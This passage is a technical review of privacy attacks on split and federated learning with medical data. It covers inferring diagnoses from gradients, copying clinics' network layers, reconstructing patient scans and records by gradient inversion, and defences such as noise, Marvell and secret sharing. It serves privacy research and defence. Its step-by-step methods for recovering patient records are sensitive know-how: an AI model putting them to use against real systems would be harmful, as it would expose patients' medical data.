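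Removing the biases from the last layer doesn't hide the diagnosis. For a single patient record, the gradient of each last-layer weight is pᵢ − yᵢ times the activation that feeds it, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of diagnosis i and yᵢ is 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0 for the others. In many networks those activations are never negative, so the weight gradients are negative or zero for the correct diagnosis and positive or zero for the rest. If the clinic takes one gradient descent step and returns updated weights instead of gradients, the signs reverse, and in a network with biases, only the correct diagnosis's bias increases.

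When a batch contains several patients, the server sees the average of their gradients, so each bias gradient is the average predicted probability of that diagnosis minus the fraction of patients in the batch who have it. If a second patient has the first diagnosis and predicted probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), that patient's gradients are (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), and the average for the two patients is (0.15, −0.25, 0.1). The negative entry proves that someone in the batch has the second diagnosis, but the first entry is positive, so it doesn't reveal that the other patient has the first diagnosis.

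The server can often work out the hidden diagnoses because it knows the network's weights and can estimate the average prediction. Early in training, for example, a network may give everyone a probability of about one third for each diagnosis. If a batch of ten patients then produces the gradient entries (−0.37, 0.03, 0.33), subtracting each entry from one third gives about 0.70, 0.30 and 0, so seven patients have the first diagnosis, three have the second and none has the third. The count is less accurate if the clinic takes several local steps before replying, because the predictions change along the way.

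A count of diagnoses does not show which patient has which one unless the server also reconstructs the records. The count could still be sensitive at a small clinic, where one case of a rare disease in a known week may be enough to identify someone.

### One gradient for each patient

Larger batches give no such cover in U-shaped split learning. The clinic returns a separate gradient for each record, because the server needs them to continue the backpropagation. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, studied what these gradients reveal when there are two possible labels. In their setting, one organisation holds the features and runs the first layers, and another holds the labels and runs the rest. The server in a U-shaped arrangement is in much the same position as the organisation without labels. The gradient it receives for a record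 is:

g = (p − y)·∇h

Here p is the predicted risk, y is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for one without, and ∇h measures how the score responds to small changes in the activations. ∇h does not depend on the label, and Li, Sun and colleagues found that its size was similar for patients with and without the disease. The size of the gradient g therefore mostly reflects the gap between p and y. If a model for a rare disease gives two patients a predicted risk of 0.1 each, the gap is 0.9 for the one who has the disease and 0.1 for the one who doesn't, so the first patient's gradient is about nine times as large.

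The disease doesn't have to be rare. In their example, put in medical terms, half the patients are ill, and the scans of every ill patient and one in ten healthy patients show a shadow. The best possible network would give everyone with a shadow a risk of 10/11 and everyone else a risk of 0. The gap is then 1/11 for every ill patient and 0 for 90% of the healthy ones. An attacker who ranked patients by gradient size would put the ill patient above the healthy one in 90% of pairs, and would be wrong only when the healthy patient has a shadow.

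A second attack uses the gradient's direction. The factor p − y is negative for ill patients and positive for healthy ones, while ∇h points in roughly the same direction for everyone. The gradients therefore form two groups pointing in roughly opposite directions. A server operator who knows that fewer than half of the patients have the disease can assume that the smaller group is ill.

One of their tests used photographs of skin lesions, with all 584 melanoma cases and nine times as many benign ones. They split a small image network after its fourth layer and scored each attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both attacks' AUCs stayed close to 1 throughout training. The direction test slightly favored the attacker by providing the gradient of one known melanoma case in each batch.

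### When the clinic keeps only the last layer

UnSplit includes a label attack for more than two classes. Erdoğan and colleagues assume that the clinic keeps only the output layer, that the server knows this layer's design, and that training uses one record at a time. The server builds a layer of the same design with random weights, calculates the gradient that each possible label would produce, and picks the label whose gradient is closest to the one from the clinic. The researchers report perfect accuracy but give no table of results.

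How much this proves depends on which gradient the server has. The published algorithm uses ∂L/∂θ₂, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the clinic's own layer, but a clinic following the U-shaped protocol instead sends the gradient with respect to the activations it received from the server.

The result is unsurprising for the weight gradient, because the server knows the activations that went into the last layer. It can divide them out and read the label from the sign rule, without a copy of the layer. The activation gradient is harder to use. It equals Wᵀ(p − y), where W is the clinic's weights, so it mixes the classes in proportions the server doesn't know, and a copy with random weights would mix them differently. The paper therefore doesn't establish perfect accuracy for the activation gradient, which is the message a clinic normally sends. With two classes, the direction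 attack fills this gap, because all the gradients from a one-layer head lie along a single line.

A server could still obtain weight gradients if it also collected and averaged the clinics' last layers between rounds, though these gradients would usually cover whole batches. Erdoğan's team acknowledged that assuming a one-layer head was simplistic, and *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* describes the attack as effective mainly when the head has only one layer.

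### Predicting the diagnosis from activations

In SDAR's attack on a U-shaped arrangement, the server trains a stand-in for the clinic's last layers alongside its simulator of the clinic's first layers. It then passes each patient's activations through its own layers and the stand-in, and takes the prediction as the patient's label.

The stand-in tends to memorise the server's auxiliary data, so Zhu and colleagues replace a fraction of the auxiliary labels with random ones during training. Without this step, accuracy fell sharply, in the worst case to below the level of guessing. The table shows results on ResNet-20 at split level 7.

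| Images | Classes | Guessing | PCAT | SDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 15.5% | 98.7% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10% | 18.1% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% | 2.3% | 73.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 37.2% |

On CIFAR-10, SDAR's accuracy was above 98% at all four split levels. Accuracy fell as the number of classes rose but remained far above guessing. The server needs labelled auxiliary data for this attack. Zhu's team also tried several settings on each dataset and reported the best result. Choosing the best setting would be harder for a real server, which wouldn't have the true labels to check against.

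The labels in these datasets name things anyone can see in the picture, such as a ship or a horse. A diagnosis may depend on a biopsy or a doctor's judgement, so a stand-in network would probably predict it less well. However, the server's layers learned from the clinics' real labels, and Zhu's team attribute part of the attack's success to what those layers retained about the records.

Clustering attacks need far less data. Liu and Lyu collect the gradients or activations of many records and use K-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points, to sort them into as many groups as there are diagnoses. One labelled example per diagnosis is enough to tell which group is which. If one diagnosis is much rarer than the others, the attacker may not need any labelled examples, because the group sizes reveal which group it is. Liu and Lyu report close to 100% accuracy from gradients on six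 datasets. After training ends, the attack uses activations alone because there are no more gradients.

In a later test, *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that grouping gradients to infer labels did very poorly even on handwritten digits, sometimes worse than guessing. In the paper's main experiments, the party with the labels ran several layers, which may explain some of the difference from earlier results. But Liu and Lyu had reported success at various cut layers, so the two results conflict.

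They also argue that clustering activations succeeds only when the labels match groups already visible in the data. To test this, they kept the same images and changed the task, for example from recognising a digit to deciding whether it was odd or even. Reported clustering accuracy on the digits fell from 85.5% to 17.0%, but they had rescaled the scores to allow for the easier guessing, dividing by the new guessing rate of 50% and multiplying by the old one of 10%. The highest possible score on that scale is 20%, and 17.0% corresponds to classifying 85% of the images correctly, so the attack worked about as well on this dataset as before.

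Such attacks are still a reasonable concern for medical data. The attackers in this study held only the network's first layers, where activations carry the least information about labels. A server in the U-shaped arrangement holds the middle layers, and the clinic's last layers must make the diagnosis from the server's final activations. Scans might, however, group by scanner or sex before they group by disease, in which case a clustering attack would find the wrong groups.

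### What it costs to protect labels

One defence is for the party with the labels to run more of the network. When Liu, Xu and colleagues moved the cut three layers earlier, the accuracy of the clustering attack fell from 37.9% to 18.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.0% to 20.5% on photographs of house numbers, while the trained network stayed about as accurate. The change did less against an attacker who used a few labelled examples to add a prediction layer to its own part of the network. That attack's accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 64.5% on house numbers and from 96.5% to 93.9% on handwritten digits.

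In that setting, moving the cut leaves fewer layers with the parties that hold the features, and Liu, Xu and colleagues warn that this may make those parties' activations easier to invert. Clinics in a U-shaped arrangement could avoid this by keeping their first layers and taking on more of the last ones, though they would have to do more computing. It is unknown whether this would stop SDAR, because the clinics in Zhu's tests kept only a pooling step and the output layer at the end of the network.

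Clinics can also add noise to the gradients before sending them. Ordinary random noise, equally strong in every direction, hides the size of a gradient better than its direction. Li, Sun and colleagues found that even a large amount left the direction attack with an AUC above 0.9 on the skin images. They proposed two alternatives:

- **max_norm** adds noise along each gradient's own line, until its expected squared size matches that of the largest gradient in the batch. It has no setting to adjust, and they warn that an unknown attack might break it.
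- **Marvell** calculates separate noise for ill and healthy patients, to minimise the AUC of the best possible attacker within a fixed noise budget. It assumes that the gradients in each group follow a bell-shaped distribution.

The noise can be far larger than the gradient. For max_norm, the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the gradient's size is √(‖g_max‖²/‖g‖² − 1). In the example with a predicted risk of 0.1, the healthy patient's gradient is a ninth of the size of the ill patient's, so this ratio is √80, or about nine. The noise averages to zero, so training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly and possibly to a worse final model.

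Marvell reduced the AUC of both attacks to about 0.5 on the skin images when its noise budget was four times the squared distance between the two groups' average gradients. Smaller budgets reduced accuracy less but leaked more. Marvell almost always leaked less than ordinary noise at the same accuracy.

These results cover diagnoses with two possible values and an attacker who analyzes each batch separately. A server receives a new gradient for the same patient each time training returns to that record, and could try to average the noise away. Li, Sun and colleagues left open whether this would work.

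Standard differential privacy does not fit this problem well because it hides whether a record contributed to a combined result, whereas here the server knows which record each gradient belongs to. Shabbir and colleagues list several attacks, including Liu and Lyu's, that still worked after clients added differentially private noise.

Another defence changes the labels. *Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (2026) combines noisy activations with label expansion, which replaces the true labels with a larger set of pseudo-labels. Without protection, clustering recovered every true group exactly. With protection, it recovered none on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but still 50% to 90% on a set of news articles. A group counts as recovered only if it has no extra or missing records, so groups could be mostly right even when the score is 0%. The result for text suggests that this defence may not adequately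 protect clinics that train on medical notes.

*Split Happens* (2025) instead has the clinic add a large random mask to the gradients of a U-shaped network, using a cryptographic method called function secret sharing, so the server can't compare its guesses with the true gradients. This avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with noise, but the clinics take on the extra work of running a cryptographic protocol.

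## Copying the clinics' part of the network

Advocates of split learning also claim that it keeps each party's part of the network private. Vepakomma's team said in 2018 that hospitals would not have to share model details, and *Oops!... They Stole it Again* still lists confidential models among the method's main goals. The reasoning, according to Pasquini and colleagues, is that a server without access to the clinics' layers can't run guessed records through them or steal a network that others helped to build.

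"Model details" can mean the architecture, the weights or the function. The architecture is the number, type, size and order of the layers. The function determines which activations the layers produce for a given record. Strictly, model architecture exposure means that an outsider learns the architecture, which reveals nothing about patients because the designers chose it before training. The weights and the function do depend on the patients' records. An attacker usually wants the function, and can approximate it well without learning the architecture or the weights, because many different networks compute nearly the same function.

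### Who knows the architecture

In federated learning, every participant knows the architecture and the weights, because the server sends the whole network to each client. In split learning, whether the server's operator knows the architecture of the clinics' layers depends on who designed them. Zhu and colleagues expect the two sides to agree on the architecture and the cut beforehand, since otherwise they could hardly exchange messages or be confident that training would work. If a researcher designed the network and runs the server, that researcher already knows the clinics' architecture.

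Clinics would gain little from designing their own layers in secret. UnSplit requires the architecture, but later attacks replace the clinic's layers with any layers that have the right input and output sizes, and the server can see the output size in the messages. In the hijacking attack of Pasquini and colleagues, a malicious server sends false gradients that push the clinic's layers to produce activations like those of a network the attacker built, and that network is deliberately as simple as possible. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports that FORA's reconstructions were about equally good with each of three standard types of layer. SDAR's error rises by only about a fifth when the server doesn't know the client's design.

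Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*, measured how much accuracy an attacker loses by guessing the design of the client's layers wrong. They trained substitutes for those layers and tested how accurately the whole network classified images with each one. On MNIST, accuracy was 73.6% with a substitute simpler than the real layers, 97.2% with one of the same design, and 97.1% with a more complex one. On CIFAR-10, it was 85.0% with a substitute built from a different type of layer and 88.9% with the correct design. An attacker who doesn't know the design can therefore choose a large network and lose very little accuracy.

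No published attack appears to work out an unknown architecture from split-learning messages. The five server-side attacks that Zhu and colleagues compare either assume the server knows the architecture or don't need it. Hiding the architecture might matter more if the server also had no data resembling the clinics' records. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether any attack could succeed without both the architecture and such data, but expect it to be very hard. However, a researcher running a medical study would usually have similar data.

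### How good UnSplit's copies were

UnSplit reconstructs records by alternately adjusting a guessed image and a guessed set of weights, so it also produces a copy of the clinic's layers. Erdoğan and colleagues tested the copies by measuring classification accuracy on images that neither side had used in training. The last row gives the original network's accuracy.

| Layers at the client | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
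|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.45% | 86.11% | 58.03% |
| 2 | 95.69% | 84.34% | 54.02% |
| 3 | 93.75% | 81.24% | 55.15% |
| 4 | 76.27% | 66.17% | 43.69% |
| 5 | 65.27% | 11.54% | 46.75% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 16.12% | 18.54% |
| Original | 98% | 88% | 71% |

When the client held one layer, the copies of the two simpler networks were within two percentage points of the originals' accuracy, and the server needed no images of its own. The CIFAR-10 copy was 13 points less accurate than the original. When the client held six layers, the accuracy of the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 copies was not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

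Gao and Zhang quote the MNIST figures of 93.75% and 63.3% as UnSplit's results for one and two convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image. This suggests that Erdoğan's team also counted the steps after each convolution as layers, so that a six-layer client had only two convolutions. On two larger standard networks, *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* found that UnSplit's copies produced activations with little resemblance to the client's. UnSplit's copying is a real threat to a clinic that runs one or two convolutions on simple images, but a weak threat in other cases.

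### Using the server's own layers to make the copy

PCAT copies the clinics' layers much more successfully because it starts from the server's half of the network, which has learned from every clinic's records and works only on activations like those the clinics' layers produce. The attacker attaches new early layers to the server's half and trains them to classify a few labelled images. To do this, the new layers must learn to produce similar activations. This step doesn't use the clinics' activations.

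The copy is more accurate if the attacker trains it during the joint training, updating it as the server's layers change. Gao and Zhang gave the server ten MNIST images, one of each digit. A network trained on those ten images alone reached 51.3% accuracy. Attaching new early layers to the server's layers after the joint training raised this to 83.1%, and training the new layers during the joint training raised it to 90.7%. The real network, trained on 60,000 images, reached 99.2%.

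The gain was larger on Tiny ImageNet, a harder task with photographs in 200 classes. With ten images per class, the server reached 13.6% accuracy by itself and 73.5% with PCAT. Gao and Zhang also tried removing one class from the server's images. When the server had no pictures of the digit 3, the copied network still recognised 95% of 3s. When it had no pictures of deer, the copied network recognised 70% of deer, compared with 95% for the original. A server operator with no cases of a rare disease might similarly end up with a network that can often diagnose it, because the server's layers were trained on data from clinic patients who had it.

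In most of these tests, the server's few images came from the client's own training set, which helps the attacker. Gao and Zhang found that accuracy fell as the server's images became less like the client's. A researcher with pilot data from one of the clinics would do nearly as well as the attacker in these tests, while one with only public scans would do worse.

U-shaped split learning doesn't prevent copying, because the attacker can train substitutes for both ends of the network. With 25 images per class on MNIST and 250 on CIFAR-10, the copied networks reached 97.0% and 93.3%.

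### Defences that protect records may not prevent copying

One defence adds a training penalty that reduces the distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence, between the records and the activations. Erdoğan and colleagues ran UnSplit against three-layer clients that used this defence. On MNIST, the client's network scored 97.4% under a weak penalty and the copy scored 98.5%. Under a penalty ten times as strong, they scored 96.3% and 96.4%. On Fashion-MNIST, the two scores were within half a point of each other. The copies came closer to the originals than they had without the defence, although those clients had trained for longer, so the tests are not strictly comparable.

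The penalty discourages activations from carrying more information about the image than the task requires. The copy has to learn only what the task requires, so there is little reason to expect the penalty to stop copying. It didn't stop PCAT, whose copy was 1.0 percentage point less accurate than the real network on MNIST with no penalty and 1.2 to 3.6 points less accurate at four strengths of the penalty.

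On Tiny ImageNet, adding the strongest random noise to the activations raised the error of PCAT's reconstructed images about tenfold, from 0.036 to 0.369, but surprisingly also raised the copy's accuracy from 74.5% to 79.5%. Gao and Zhang suggest that noise slows the real network's training, which lets the copy keep up. Noise that clinics add to hide their patients' scans may therefore not protect their part of the network.

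### Why a copy matters to patients

With a good copy of the clinics' layers, the server can run as many public scans as it likes through the copy and use the outputs to train a decoder. PCAT then refines each reconstructed image until the copy's output matches the real activations.

If the clinics keep using the split network for diagnosis after training ends, the server can also use the same copy to reconstruct the records of people who became patients long afterwards.

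How well this works depends on how closely the copy's activations match the clinic's, and classification accuracy is a poor measure of that. Zhu's team found that a substitute could classify images about as well as the real network and still be useless for decoding the client's activations. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* measured the match directly using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The table shows those results and the quality of the reconstructed images when the network was split at the second of four tested depths.

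| Attack | CIFAR-10: match of activations | CIFAR-10: image SSIM | CelebA: match of activations | CelebA: image SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnSplit | 0.200 | 0.101 | 0.333 | 0.170 |
| PCAT | 0.592 | 0.642 | 0.480 | 0.316 |
| FORA | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.778 | 0.476 |

Within each dataset, the closer the copy's activations were to the client's, the better the reconstructions. FORA trains its copy only to match the activations, while PCAT trains its copy to get the right answer. A copy can get the right answer with activations unlike the client's, and the server can still use it to diagnose patients without the clinics. The accuracy figures are therefore a better measure of the loss to the network's owners than of the risk to patients.

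A malicious server has to choose between revealing records and copying the clinics' layers. The hijacking attack can reveal records because it replaces the medical task with the attacker's own, but the clinics' layers then never learn to support a diagnosis, so the server has no useful function to copy.

### Clinics that copy the server's part

A clinic might also want a copy of the whole network. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) studied this for splitfed in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*. The attacker is a client that has the clients' layers in full and knows the design of the server's layers but not their weights. The server never reveals its predictions, but it has to return gradients so the clients can train.

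Gradients can reveal the server's weights. If the server had a single linear layer that computed a score w·a from the activations a, the gradient of the score with respect to a would be w itself, so one message would reveal the layer. The weights of deeper networks are harder to recover from gradients, so attacks approximate the layers instead. In one attack, the client starts from random noise and a chosen label, and uses the returned gradients to adjust the noise until the server's layers confidently assign it that label. Repeating this many times gives the client a synthetic training set, which it uses to train a substitute for the server's layers.

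The attacks were tested on an 11-layer image network that classified CIFAR-10 with 91.9% accuracy. The table gives the copied network's accuracy when the clients were fine-tuning a pretrained network. In that case the server's weights barely change, so the gradients stay consistent.

| Layers at the server | Best attack without training images | Best attack with 1,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
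| 2 | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 84.9% | 90.8% |
| 8 | 35.5% | 71.3% |

The paper's main figure of over 90% for a five-layer server part comes from attackers who held 1,000 of the real training images. The best of those attacks used no gradients. The client kept its own layers, replaced the server's with untrained ones and trained the combined network on its images. A client that trained the whole network from scratch on the same images reached only 49.6%, so most of the gain came from layers that the whole group had trained.

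Hospitals in a consortium have real training data, so this simple attack is the main concern. It also worked when the clients trained the network from scratch. With five layers at the server and ten clients holding 5,000 images each, one client's copy reached 89.9% accuracy, against 72.6% for a network it trained alone. Without training images, the best attack on the same five layers reached only 40.0%, because the server's layers kept changing and the gradients were inconsistent, but it reached 86.0% when the server held two layers.

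The network was more difficult to copy accurately when its task was harder. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the copy made with 1,000 images was more than 20 points less accurate than the original. Li, Rakin and colleagues also tried a penalty that keeps the clients' weights small. The mildest penalty gave modest protection for the accuracy lost, lowering the copy's accuracy from 90.2% to 87.5% and the original's from 91.7% to 90.4%.

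Giving the server more layers protects its part better but makes patients' images easier to reconstruct. In the same experiments, moving the cut so that the server held five layers instead of four roughly halved the reconstruction error, from 0.0217 to 0.0114. A researcher who wants to keep the server's part from the clinics therefore has a reason to give the server more layers, but the clinics have a reason to object.

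### Ownership of a jointly trained network

In federated learning, every participant has a complete copy of the finished network, so nothing technical stops any of them from using it. Li, Rakin and colleagues point out that even a client that contributed no data could download it. Who may use or sell the network depends entirely on what the participants agreed.

In split learning, neither side can make a diagnosis without the other's layers. This enforces joint ownership only if neither side has enough suitable data to copy the other's layers. Gao and Zhang describe a company and a partner that train a network together for profit, with the company supplying the computing and the partner supplying the data. If the company copies its partner's layers, it can drop the partner and keep the revenue. A university team that later founds a company around its diagnostic network would have the same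 opportunity.

Deleting the activations at the end of a study wouldn't remove the risk, because PCAT can work from the server's trained layers and a small set of labelled images. The clinics would also find it hard to prove that someone had copied their part. The copying leaves no trace in the messages, and the substitute has its own weights and perhaps a different architecture, so its layers would not match the clinics' layers. A contract that only forbids taking the clinics' weights or software might not cover a substitute. To cover one, the contract would have to restrict training a replacement for the other side's layers and say who may run the complete network after the study.

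## Reconstructing patient records from federated updates

In split learning, an attacker usually has to copy the clinics' layers before reconstructing anyone's record. A federated server can skip that step because it sent the clinics the whole network and knows every weight. But it doesn't receive a separate message for each patient, so gradient inversion means recovering individual records from an update that combines them.

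### When division is enough

For one kind of network, this takes only division. Suppose a network for tables starts with a fully connected layer. One neuron in that layer (a unit that computes one weighted sum) calculates s = w₁·age + w₂·creatinine + b, where creatinine is a blood measure of kidney function and b is the bias. Raising b by a tiny amount raises s by the same amount, while raising w₁ by that amount raises s by the patient's age times as much. So the gradient for each weight equals the patient's value for that field times the gradient for the bias:

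∂L/∂wᵢ = xᵢ · ∂L/∂b

If a patient is 62 with a creatinine of 1.4 and a neuron's bias gradient is −0.5, the neuron's weight gradients are −31 and −0.7. The server can divide these by −0.5 to recover 62 and 1.4 exactly, without guessing or auxiliary data, and the same division would work on a record with thousands of fields. It fails if the record doesn't activate the neuron, because the neuron's gradients are then all zero. But a layer often has hundreds of neurons, and the server needs only one that the record activates.

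Division no longer recovers a patient's record when the batch contains a second patient. If this patient is 40, has a creatinine of 0.9 and produces a bias gradient of 0.2, the weight gradients are 8 and 0.18. The server receives only the sum of the two patients' gradients, which is −23 and −0.52 for the weights and −0.3 for the bias. (Averaging them would give the same ratios.) Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient now gives an age of about 76.7 and a creatinine of 1.73, which match neither patient.

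Each patient's weight in this mix is their share of the bias gradient, here 5/3 for the first and −2/3 for the second. Because a share can be negative, the mix can fall outside the range of the real patients' values. A 77-year-old with a creatinine of 1.73 still looks ordinary, so the server might not detect the mistake. A yes-or-no field would make it easier to detect. If the records coded the first patient's sex as 1 and the second's as 0, the division would return 1.67, which matches neither code.

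If a neuron outputs zero for negative sums, its gradients combine only the records of patients who activate it. When just one patient in the batch does, dividing the neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient recovers that patient's record exactly. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes passive attacks that exploit related patterns in the gradients of fully connected layers and work on batches of up to 200 records. These attacks require the number of records in the batch to be smaller than the number of fields in each record. Images and text usually meet this condition, but tables rarely do.

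### Searching for an image with the same gradient

Image networks usually begin with convolutions. The gradient of a convolution's filter adds up contributions from every position in the picture, so dividing it doesn't return the picture. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han replaced the division with a search:

1. The server starts with an image of random noise and a random label.
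2. It runs the image through its own copy of the network and calculates the gradient that this image and label would have produced.
3. It measures the distance between that gradient and the one the clinic sent.
4. It adjusts the pixels and the label to reduce the distance, and repeats from step 2 thousands of times.

If x* and y* are the patient's image and label, and d is the distance, the server looks for the x and y that minimise:

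d(∇L(x, y), ∇L(x*, y*))

The search resembles UnSplit, except that UnSplit's server must also estimate the weights. The search is slow because every adjustment requires the derivative of a gradient. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, note that the 2019 version worked only on images up to 64 by 64 pixels and needed an optimiser that required a lot of computation.

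Jonas Geiping and colleagues made the attack more practical in *Inverting Gradients* (2020). They compared only the directions of the two gradients, using cosine similarity, and added the total-variation penalty that UnSplit later used to favour smooth images. With g(x) for the guess's gradient and g* for the clinic's, the server minimises:

1 − ⟨g(x), g*⟩ / (‖g(x)‖·‖g*‖) + λ·TV(x)

The server usually works out the label first, from the signs in the last layer's gradient, and then searches only for the image.

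Larger batches make reconstruction harder because the server must search for all the images at once, and many different sets of images produce nearly the same average gradient. Several local steps make it harder still, because the server must simulate the clinic's training on guessed images. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025, revised 2026), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues observe that the basic objective these attacks optimize has hardly changed since 2019. They attribute most of the improvement in attacks to researchers giving the attacker easier conditions or more outside knowledge.

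### Using a model of what scans look like

An attacker can get outside knowledge from a generative model, which learns from a large collection of images to produce new ones of the same kind. The attacker can use the model to keep the search among realistic images. A diffusion model, for example, makes a new image by starting with pure noise and removing the noise in many small steps.

Wang, Gan and colleagues, in *GradInvDiff*, trained diffusion models on public medical images and used the clinic's gradient to steer the cleaning. At each step, the attacker takes the model's suggestion for the next image, μ, and adjusts it five times to bring its gradient closer to the clinic's, which gives μ*. It then blends the two:

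next image = γ·μ* + (1 − γ)·μ

The attacker also adds a little noise, but only in the direction of the adjustment. The setting γ falls steadily from 1 to 0, so the clinic's gradient mainly affects the outlines and the diffusion model mainly affects the fine detail. The server is honest-but-curious.

The attack was tested on liver CT slices and blood-cell images of 64 by 64 pixels and on chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels. The table gives SSIM scores for updates from a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network.

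| Images | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | GradInvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver CT | 0.079 | 0.382 | 0.711 |
| Blood cells | 0.192 | 0.449 | 0.578 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.021 | 0.264 | 0.471 |

An earlier diffusion attack scored 0.487 on the X-rays, slightly higher than GradInvDiff, but GradInvDiff did better on a measure designed to match human perception.

The reconstructions got clearly worse in larger batches, although Wang and colleagues describe them as stable. On blood cells, SSIM fell from 0.578 for a single image to 0.499 for a batch of four and 0.390 for a batch of eight. PSNR fell from 17.8 to 12.9 decibels, which corresponds to a large mean squared error of about 0.05. As with a decoder trained on public X-rays, a small lesion in the reconstruction might not be the patient's, because the diffusion model has the most influence when fine detail appears.

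### When the server alters the network

A malicious server can recover a patient's record without a search by choosing the network's weights itself. Suppose it gives every neuron in a fully connected first layer the same weights, so that each responds only to age, but different biases, so that one neuron switches on for patients over 60 and the next for patients over 65. Subtracting the second neuron's gradient from the first's leaves only the contribution of patients between 60 and 65. If there is just one such patient, dividing the weight part of this difference by the bias part gives that patient's whole record, however many others were in the batch.

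The attack by Diana and colleagues works this way, but uses a random weighted sum of all the fields instead of age. The server also sets the later layers so that each neuron affects the output equally for every patient, because otherwise the subtraction would leave traces of other patients' records. In each round, the server discards the empty slices and divides the occupied ones more finely.

Earlier attacks of this kind could not tell a real record from a mixture of several records. Diana's team solved this with a check between rounds. After dividing a slice, the server tests whether the old slice's gradient is a weighted sum of the new slices' gradients. It is if each new slice holds at most one patient. If two patients still share a slice, it almost certainly is not, because the server also changes the last layer each round, which changes how much each patient contributes to the mixture.

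In a test on census records used to predict income, the client held 2,048 records and took one training step on all of them in each round. The server recovered every record exactly in 11 rounds and could confirm in the next round that they were all correct. The best earlier method needed 20 rounds, even with its main setting tuned to the client's data. After four rounds, that method had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

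The server needed no auxiliary data, only the possible range of each field. The clients had to run a fully connected network and apply whatever weights the server sent. Valadi and colleagues point out that clients can detect such manipulation by inspecting the model, and a first layer whose neurons all have identical weights should be easy to spot. But someone has to write the code for that check, and if a researcher supplies the clinics' software, the clinics would need their own.

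### What batch normalisation gives away

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a steady range. During training, such a layer subtracts the batch's average from each activation and divides by the batch's standard deviation. It also keeps a running average of these statistics for use after training, when the network may have to judge a single scan. With the usual setting, each training step updates the running average like this:

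new = 0.9 · old + 0.1 · batch

In ordinary federated learning, the clinic returns its running averages with the weights. The server knows the old value it sent and the new one it receives, so after a single local step it can calculate the batch's own statistic as 10 · new − 9 · old. If it sent an average of 2.0 and gets back 2.3, the batch's average was 5.0. For a batch of one, these statistics describe one patient's image, layer by layer. As the server searches for the image, it penalizes guesses whose statistics don't match. Earlier attacks compared guesses with the running averages themselves, which are mostly the server's own old values. Valadi and colleagues introduced the exact calculation and found that it improved the reconstructions.

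Batch normalisation also makes the search harder. Each activation depends on the statistics of the current batch, so the gradient depends on the unknown images in a more complicated way. Many early attacks avoided this by assuming that the clients trained in inference mode, where the layer uses stored averages and applies a fixed scaling. Hatamizadeh and colleagues point out that modern networks rarely train that way. They found that an attack based on this assumption failed when the clients updated their statistics, and worked only after they modelled those updates.

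Withholding the statistics gives limited protection. Valadi and colleagues estimated them from auxiliary images and reconstructed images slightly better than earlier attacks that had the clinic's running averages, although they chose the auxiliary batch that gave the best reconstruction.

### Tests on medical images

Hatamizadeh's team, at the chipmaker Nvidia, ran the most informative test for hospitals. They simulated a consortium training a pretrained ResNet-18 to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, then repeated the test with retinal photographs. Eight clients each held between 8 and 512 images and trained on all of them once, in batches of four or eight, before sending an update. A ninth client had one image and took one training step. The attacker started each reconstruction from an average chest X-ray, made from a different public collection.

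Only the ninth client leaked, and comparing its reconstruction with the consortium's images identified the correct original. The client that took one step on eight images did not leak, and neither did the one that took two steps on batches of four. Attacks late in training produced sharper images that looked like real chest X-rays but didn't match any patient in the training set.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues judged leakage by comparing each reconstruction's SSIM with that of the average X-ray the attacker started from. For one patient's image, the average X-ray already scored 0.37, and a reconstruction that scores no higher gives the attacker no new information. This makes GradInvDiff's 0.471 on chest X-rays less impressive, although the two studies used different X-ray collections. Hatamizadeh's team also found that a reconstruction could score about 0.5 and still be unrecognisable. They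 did not test attacks that use generative models.

Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that four centres trained together to turn brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy (*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*). From updates based on one image slice, the attack recovered only the rough shape of the head, with a structural similarity index (SSIM) of 0.16 and a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 11 decibels. It stopped improving about halfway through its 30,000 iterations.

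They call this an upper bound on the risk because real updates would cover more patients. It is an upper bound only for the attack they ran, the 2019 search with an added mask that limited it to the patient's anatomy. They gave the attacker no smoothness penalty, batch statistics or generative model. The 2019 search was by far the weakest method in the GradInvDiff tests.

Nielsen, Wilms and Forkert (2025), in *A novel gradient inversion attack framework to investigate privacy vulnerabilities*, attacked networks that estimate a person's age from retinal photographs, and used public images to sharpen the reconstructions. With each of three standard networks, the reconstructed blood vessels were enough to identify more than 92% of the people in the training set.

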